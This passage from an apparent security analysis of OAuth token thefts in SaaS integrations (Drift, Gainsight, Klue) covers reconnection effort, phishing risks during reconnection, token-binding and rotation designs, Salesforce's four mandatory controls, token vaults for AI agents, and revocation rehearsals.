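| 45 minutes for each of two platforms, plus two minutes for each of 40 salespeople to reconnect a mailbox | 1,983 hours |
| 45 minutes per platform, with two administrators present throughout | 3,150 hours |

The times for Skilljar and Northpass come from the vendor and leave out the days a customer may spend reviewing a package or finding a time when both administrators are free, so the actual times are likely longer.

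The vendor's staff can also become a bottleneck. Holding a half-hour call with each of the 700 customers before turning on its sync would take 350 hours. Ten people who each spend six hours a day on calls would need almost six working days, and the last customer's data would be out of date all that time, even with its connection approved.

Renewals add to the total every 30 days. Brown allows ten minutes for the authorization step alone, so renewing 700 Salesforce connections would take about 117 hours each time, not including repairs to the gaps in the data.

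### Narrowing access before consenting again

An administrator approving a new grant can easily give the integration less access than it had before. The first decision is whether to reconnect it at all. If nobody missed the Slack connection during a month-long outage, the company can leave it off and delete any of its remaining grants and keys.

For the connections it does need, the company should use a dedicated integration account with only the permissions the integration requires. Those permissions vary. According to Brown's guide for PX, the usage-tracking product, an account that only brings Salesforce data into PX needs read permission, while one that also sends data back needs write permission for specific types of record. The Customer Communities export works only if the account can create, read, change and delete three types of record.

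Salesforce also recommends that administrators choose which groups of users may use an installed app, instead of letting everyone authorize it themselves. They should review the list of connected apps at the same time and remove unused grants.

*Staircase Integration Reconnection Guide* (Brown, 2025) estimates that a basic reconnection of Staircase, Gainsight's tool for analysing customer relationships, takes 30 minutes, or one to two hours if the customer also reviews its configuration. Removing permissions during a reconnection can also make failures harder to diagnose, as the fault of 18 December suggests. A company in a hurry could set up the restricted account first, test one sync, and leave the wider clean-up for the following week. It should set a date for the clean-up, because the work will seem less urgent once the data is flowing again.

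### Telling a real request from a fake one

A mass reconnection gives phishers a good opportunity, because thousands of administrators expect a message asking them to approve an app. No known public account of the Drift, Gainsight or Klue breach describes a fake request of this kind, but the genuine requests had several features that security training teaches people to distrust.

Gainsight's first instructions in December linked directly to the package that still set off a warning during installation. Customers could instead grant an unfamiliar permission. Gainsight also linked directly to the PX package, since customers might not find it by searching AppExchange. An attacker could have copied these instructions and changed only the link.

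Salesloft caused a different kind of confusion in September 2025, when it asked customers to disregard any automated notifications Drift might send during a weekend of security testing, according to Clari/Salesloft. These messages would have come from the real system.

An administrator can check a request in a few minutes:

- **Start from the vendor's own settings page.** Open it from a saved bookmark, not from a link in the message. If the vendor really needs a new authorization, the page should show the connection as disconnected.
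- **Look for the platform's approval.** The platform's own notices should show that the app may connect again. If they don't mention it, open a support case with the platform.
- **Check the login address and the app's identity.** The login page must belong to the platform. An app's name proves little, because anyone can copy it, so compare the client ID or package link with one that the vendor confirms through a support ticket. An old client ID may not match, since the vendor may have registered a new app.
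- **Compare the permissions with the old ones.** Ask the vendor to explain any new permission before approving it.
- **Refuse codes and unexpected calls.** Reconnecting an integration that runs on the vendor's servers should not require an administrator to type in a code supplied by a caller. Gainsight offered customers help from "Restoration Specialists", a role that a fraudster could easily claim, so the customer should arrange any such call through its own support ticket.

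The second check matters even when the vendor really sent the message. Salesloft's request to reconnect Drift in August 2025 was genuine, but the intruder may still have been in Drift's systems at the time.

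## Building integrations so that revocation costs less

Reconnecting a vendor's 700 customers to three platforms could take their administrators more than 1,500 hours. A vendor can reduce that work through how it builds its integration, before any theft. Design choices can help in two ways, by making a stolen token less useful and by letting someone cut off fewer customers at once. Most of the measures that security teams recommend do the first, but few do the second.

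### Tokens that need a key

Most OAuth access tokens work for anyone who presents them. A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key, which the vendor can keep apart from its token store. One way to do this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*. It works as follows:

1. The vendor's server creates a private key and a matching public key.
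2. When it asks the platform for an access token, it attaches a short signed message, called a proof, which contains the public key.
3. The platform issues the token and ties it to that public key.
4. The server signs a new proof for every later request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the access token.
5. The platform refuses the request unless the proof matches both the request and the token's public key.

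Mutual TLS serves the same purpose at the transport layer. The vendor's server presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the platform compares the certificate's key with the one tied to the token.

DPoP has a gap that affects most vendors. The standard ties a refresh token to the key only if the app has no credentials of its own. For server apps, Fett and colleagues rely on the platform's existing check of the app's credentials, partly so that the vendor can replace those credentials without losing its refresh tokens. A thief with both a refresh token and the client secret could therefore create a new key and obtain access tokens tied to it. The vendor can close the gap by replacing the secret with a private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key.

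Platforms also have to support these methods. Google's *DPoP Adoption Guide* explains how to add DPoP to apps that use its OAuth platform. Salesforce does not include DPoP or mutual TLS among the controls it now requires of vendors.

### Limiting where tokens work

An address allowlist, which accepts a token only from the vendor's known internet addresses, is simpler because the vendor's software needs no new keys.

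Okta, whose allowlist had blocked a stolen Drift token, also escaped the Gainsight theft, according to its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). The Gainsight case is weaker evidence for allowlists because Okta does not describe any attempt to use a Gainsight token. Drift and Gainsight had both published their address ranges before the thefts, so other Salesforce customers could have set the same restriction. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler, which lost data through Drift, concluded afterwards that it should restrict tokens by address and rotate them more often.

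Customers can use this control only where the platform offers it, and Okta complains that many do not.

If the platform checks the address on every request for data, a stolen access token fails immediately outside the approved addresses. If it checks only requests for new tokens, a thief can keep using a stolen access token until it expires.

### Rotation and short lives

With refresh token rotation, each refresh token works once, and the platform then issues a replacement. With reuse detection, the platform revokes that replacement if someone presents a used token, because it cannot tell whether the vendor or a thief holds the replacement. The customer then has to authorize the app again, according to IETF security guidance.

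Reuse detection is unusual because it both makes stolen tokens less useful and disconnects only the grants on which the platform detected a reused token. A thief who tries every token in the store could still cause every customer to be disconnected.

The method detects theft only if both the vendor and the thief use the token. If a customer has stopped using the integration, the vendor's server may never refresh the token again, and the thief can keep exchanging tokens without raising an alarm. The vendor should therefore revoke a customer's grants when the customer leaves. A programming fault can also look like theft, because two of the vendor's servers may try to refresh the same token at once. Salesforce warns developers to handle this case, and a vendor that doesn't could disconnect its own customers.

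Shorter-lived access tokens reduce the time a token keeps working after revocation, which is the last part of the exposure window, but they have to be refreshed more often. If a vendor has 28,000 grants in constant use, hour-long tokens require about eight refreshes a second, while five-minute tokens require about 93. Refreshing only when an agent has work to do would lower both figures.

### Salesforce's four controls

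Salesforce has made some of these measures compulsory. The rules cover apps that a vendor provides and that more than two customers use in their live tenants. By 11 May 2026, vendors had to adopt four controls:

- **PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).** The app creates a random string and sends its hash with the request for consent. It must supply the original string when it exchanges the one-time code for tokens, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it alone. This protects the consent step and does nothing for tokens already in the vendor's store.
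- **Refresh token rotation.** Each refresh cancels the old token.
- **An idle limit.** Salesforce cancels a refresh token that nobody has used for 30 days.
- **An allowlist for refresh requests.** Vendors can list up to 256 addresses from which Salesforce will accept a refresh token.

After changing its software to work with the controls, a vendor confirms on the app's setup page that it has finished. Salesforce then locks the controls so that the vendor can never switch them off, though the vendor can still update the addresses. Salesforce therefore advises vendors to test every integration before confirming.

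The lock would stop an intruder with a vendor's administrator account from turning off rotation. It apparently would not stop the intruder from adding an address to the allowlist, so the vendor should watch for changes to that list. Salesforce can enforce its own settings, but it relies on the vendor's declaration for changes inside the vendor's software, such as storing new refresh tokens securely.

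Vendors that miss the deadline risk temporary or permanent suspension, or removal from Salesforce's marketplace, AgentExchange. Enforcement may be gentler in practice. Docusign (2026), an e-signature vendor, was still deploying the four controls in early August, almost three months late, though Salesforce may have given it more time. Customers should ask a vendor whether it has locked the controls rather than assume it met the deadline.

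Gainsight acted earlier. On 9 January 2026, Brown (2026) announced in *Gainsight CS* that the main product's Salesforce connector now had shorter refresh token lifetimes, rotation, PKCE and trusted address ranges. Brown does not give the new token lifetime. The changes apply only to the Salesforce connector, though the announcement also mentions that HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong were reconnected.

### Fewer customers behind each client

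A vendor can make a platform-wide cutoff smaller by registering more clients, provided it also separates the systems behind them.

Suppose a vendor divides its 700 customers evenly among seven regional OAuth clients, each with its own secret, servers and token store. If an intruder reaches one region, the platform can disable that client and leave the other 600 customers connected. At 45 minutes per reconnection, this spares those customers 450 hours of work on one platform. If all seven secrets and sets of tokens are in one database, an intruder who reaches it takes them all, and the platform has to disable all seven clients.

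Proof that Gainsight's other products were separate from its main one came two weeks after Salesforce cut them off. A vendor could have an outside firm check that separation in advance and give the report to each platform, which might let the platform make a narrower cutoff in the first hour. Clients used for signing in should also have their own callback domain, because Google searched for clients by domain and locked some users out of Gainsight as a result.

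**By customer.** In July 2026, MeshMesh's *Connect Salesforce with your own External Client App* (2026) announced a more thorough division, in which each customer can create its own OAuth client in Salesforce for MeshMesh's AI agents to use from the company's servers. A customer can delete its client without affecting anyone else, and a thief needs a different client secret for each customer.

The drawback is that if every customer is at risk, Salesforce could not disable one shared client and would have to find hundreds of separate ones, perhaps by their callback addresses. Clients that customers create themselves also seem to fall outside Salesforce's four-control rule, which covers apps the vendor provides, so each customer would have to turn on the protections itself. Regional clients are probably the better choice for a vendor with many small customers, while a large company with its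 own security staff may prefer a client it controls.

### Keeping tokens away from agents

A vault is a service that stores the tokens and uses them on an agent's behalf. The agent holds only a reference, such as "customer 48, Salesforce", which it sends to the vault with each request. The vault checks whether the agent is allowed to make the request, adds the token, calls the platform and returns the answer. Someone who tricks the agent into revealing everything it holds therefore doesn't get the token.

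Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a similar arrangement for the application an agent uses. A gateway between the agent and the application gives each agent its own revocable key. Revoking a key must take effect immediately at every address the gateway serves, and the gateway must record any later requests it refuses. An operator could therefore cut off one agent without revoking the customer's grant, so the customer would not have to reconnect.

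Zhu and colleagues state that the design cannot protect against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway. A vault has the same weakness, and it also puts many customers' tokens in one place, as Composio did before the theft of May 2026.

### When the intruder runs code inside the vendor

The Klue breach is a hard test for all these designs because the intruder's code ran inside the service that used customers' tokens, and code running there can do whatever the service can do.

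| Design | Makes a stolen token less useful? | Allows a smaller cutoff? | When the intruder runs code inside the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP or mutual TLS | Yes, if the thief lacks the key | No | The code can copy the key, or have it sign requests |
| Address allowlist | Yes, outside the approved addresses | No | The code sends requests from an approved address |
| Rotation with reuse detection | Yes, after the next refresh | Yes, to the grants with reused tokens | The code copies each new token as it arrives |
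| Short-lived access tokens | Yes, once they expire | No | The code keeps collecting new ones |
| Separate clients by region or customer | Yes, if the thief lacks that client's secret | Yes | It fails if the code can reach every client's store |
| Separate clients by product | Yes, if the thief lacks that client's secret | Yes | It fails if the products share servers or a store |
| Vault | Yes, a stolen reference is useless outside the vendor | Yes, to one agent or customer | The code asks the vault for data, or takes the tokens if it controls the vault |

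Some of these designs still help at that point. If the private key is in a hardware module, the thief can use the tokens only while able to reach the module, as the IETF guidance explains. A vault on separate servers has much the same effect. The thief has to send every query through the vendor, so the vendor can end the theft by shutting down its own service, without waiting for nine platforms to act. Shutting down the servers, as Klue did, does not stop a thief who has already copied ordinary tokens.

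Even with DPoP, code running inside the vendor's systems could sign proofs dated in the future and send them to the thief for later use. The platform can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the platform supplies.

A vault can also require each service to prove its identity with a short-lived certificate, issued after a check on the running process. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate identifies the container (the packaged program) but cannot guarantee what it will do next. Klue's altered service might well have passed the check.

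It is unclear how much an allowlist would have helped Klue's customers. Obsidian Security found that the thieves connected from outside Klue's usual cloud. If so, an allowlist applied to all requests would have blocked them. But Klue writes that Salesforce warned it of activity "originating from Klue's API integration service". If the requests came from Klue's servers, an allowlist would have let them through, though the phrase may mean only that they carried Klue's client ID.

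The thefts took place a month after Salesforce's deadline, and Klue didn't say in its published summary whether its app had the four controls. Even if the app had them, Salesforce's compulsory allowlist checks only token refreshes, so it wouldn't have blocked use of the access tokens that the thieves held along with the refresh tokens.

### How many organisations monitor their grants

These designs rely on people to notice some thefts, and available evidence suggests that few organisations are looking. In a Material Security survey reported by The Hacker News, 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale, and another 33% used manual methods such as spreadsheets. Yet 80% of security leaders called unmanaged grants a significant or critical risk.

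Material Security sells a product that monitors grants in Google Workspace and revokes risky ones, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The article, which it contributed, gives neither the sample size nor the method. It also says that the thieves in the Drift breach probably got their tokens through phishing, but Mandiant found that they took them from Drift's cloud environment. The figures make it plausible that weak monitoring is common, but they are too poorly documented to show how common.

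### Rehearsing a revocation

A vendor can find out how long a revocation takes by doing one in its test tenants. No vendor in the main cases appears to have published the results of such a rehearsal. A useful one might go like this:

1. Give the test tenant on every platform several users, a scheduled job and an API key, since real customers have all three.
2. Set two targets, one for how long a stolen token may work after the alarm and one for how long the integration may stay disconnected.
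3. Have a colleague use a test token from an unapproved address without warning the staff on duty. Record when they notice. If they don't, send them the kind of brief warning that a platform would send.
4. Let them decide what to revoke and do it, using their normal tools. Record the time of the decision, the last revocation and the first refused request on each platform.
5. Reconnect each tenant by following the instructions written for customers. Stop the clock when a sync has finished and someone has checked the data.

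Suppose the targets are 90 minutes of exposure after the alarm and a four-hour outage. The results, in minutes, might be:

| Stage | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C, which uses an API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Decision to last revocation | 5 | 5 | 110 |
| Last revocation to first refusal | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| **Exposure after the alarm** | **42** | **100** | **146** |
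| **Outage until the data is correct** | **150** | **95** | **260** |

Platform B misses the exposure target because its access tokens last an hour. Platform C misses both targets, perhaps because the staff had to find the one administrator who could delete the key. Cutting B's token lifetime to 15 minutes would reduce its exposure to 55 minutes, but the whole integration would still be exposed for 146 minutes. The vendor should fix C first, for example by replacing the pasted key with an OAuth connection.

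A test tenant has only a few grants, so the vendor has to adjust the result for its real customers. If revoking 28,000 grants on Platform B adds 47 minutes, the platform's exposure rises to 147 minutes, the longest of the three. The vendor's staff also know the settings pages better than customers do, so asking two or three customers to reconnect a sandbox would give a more realistic measure of the outage.

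Vendors should hold the first rehearsal before they lock Salesforce's controls, because a fault in how they handle rotated tokens is much easier to fix while they can still turn rotation off. The rehearsal cannot measure how long a platform will take to approve a reconnection. Gainsight waited 20 days for Salesforce's approval, so a vendor that meets a four-hour target in rehearsal should not promise customers a four-hour outage.
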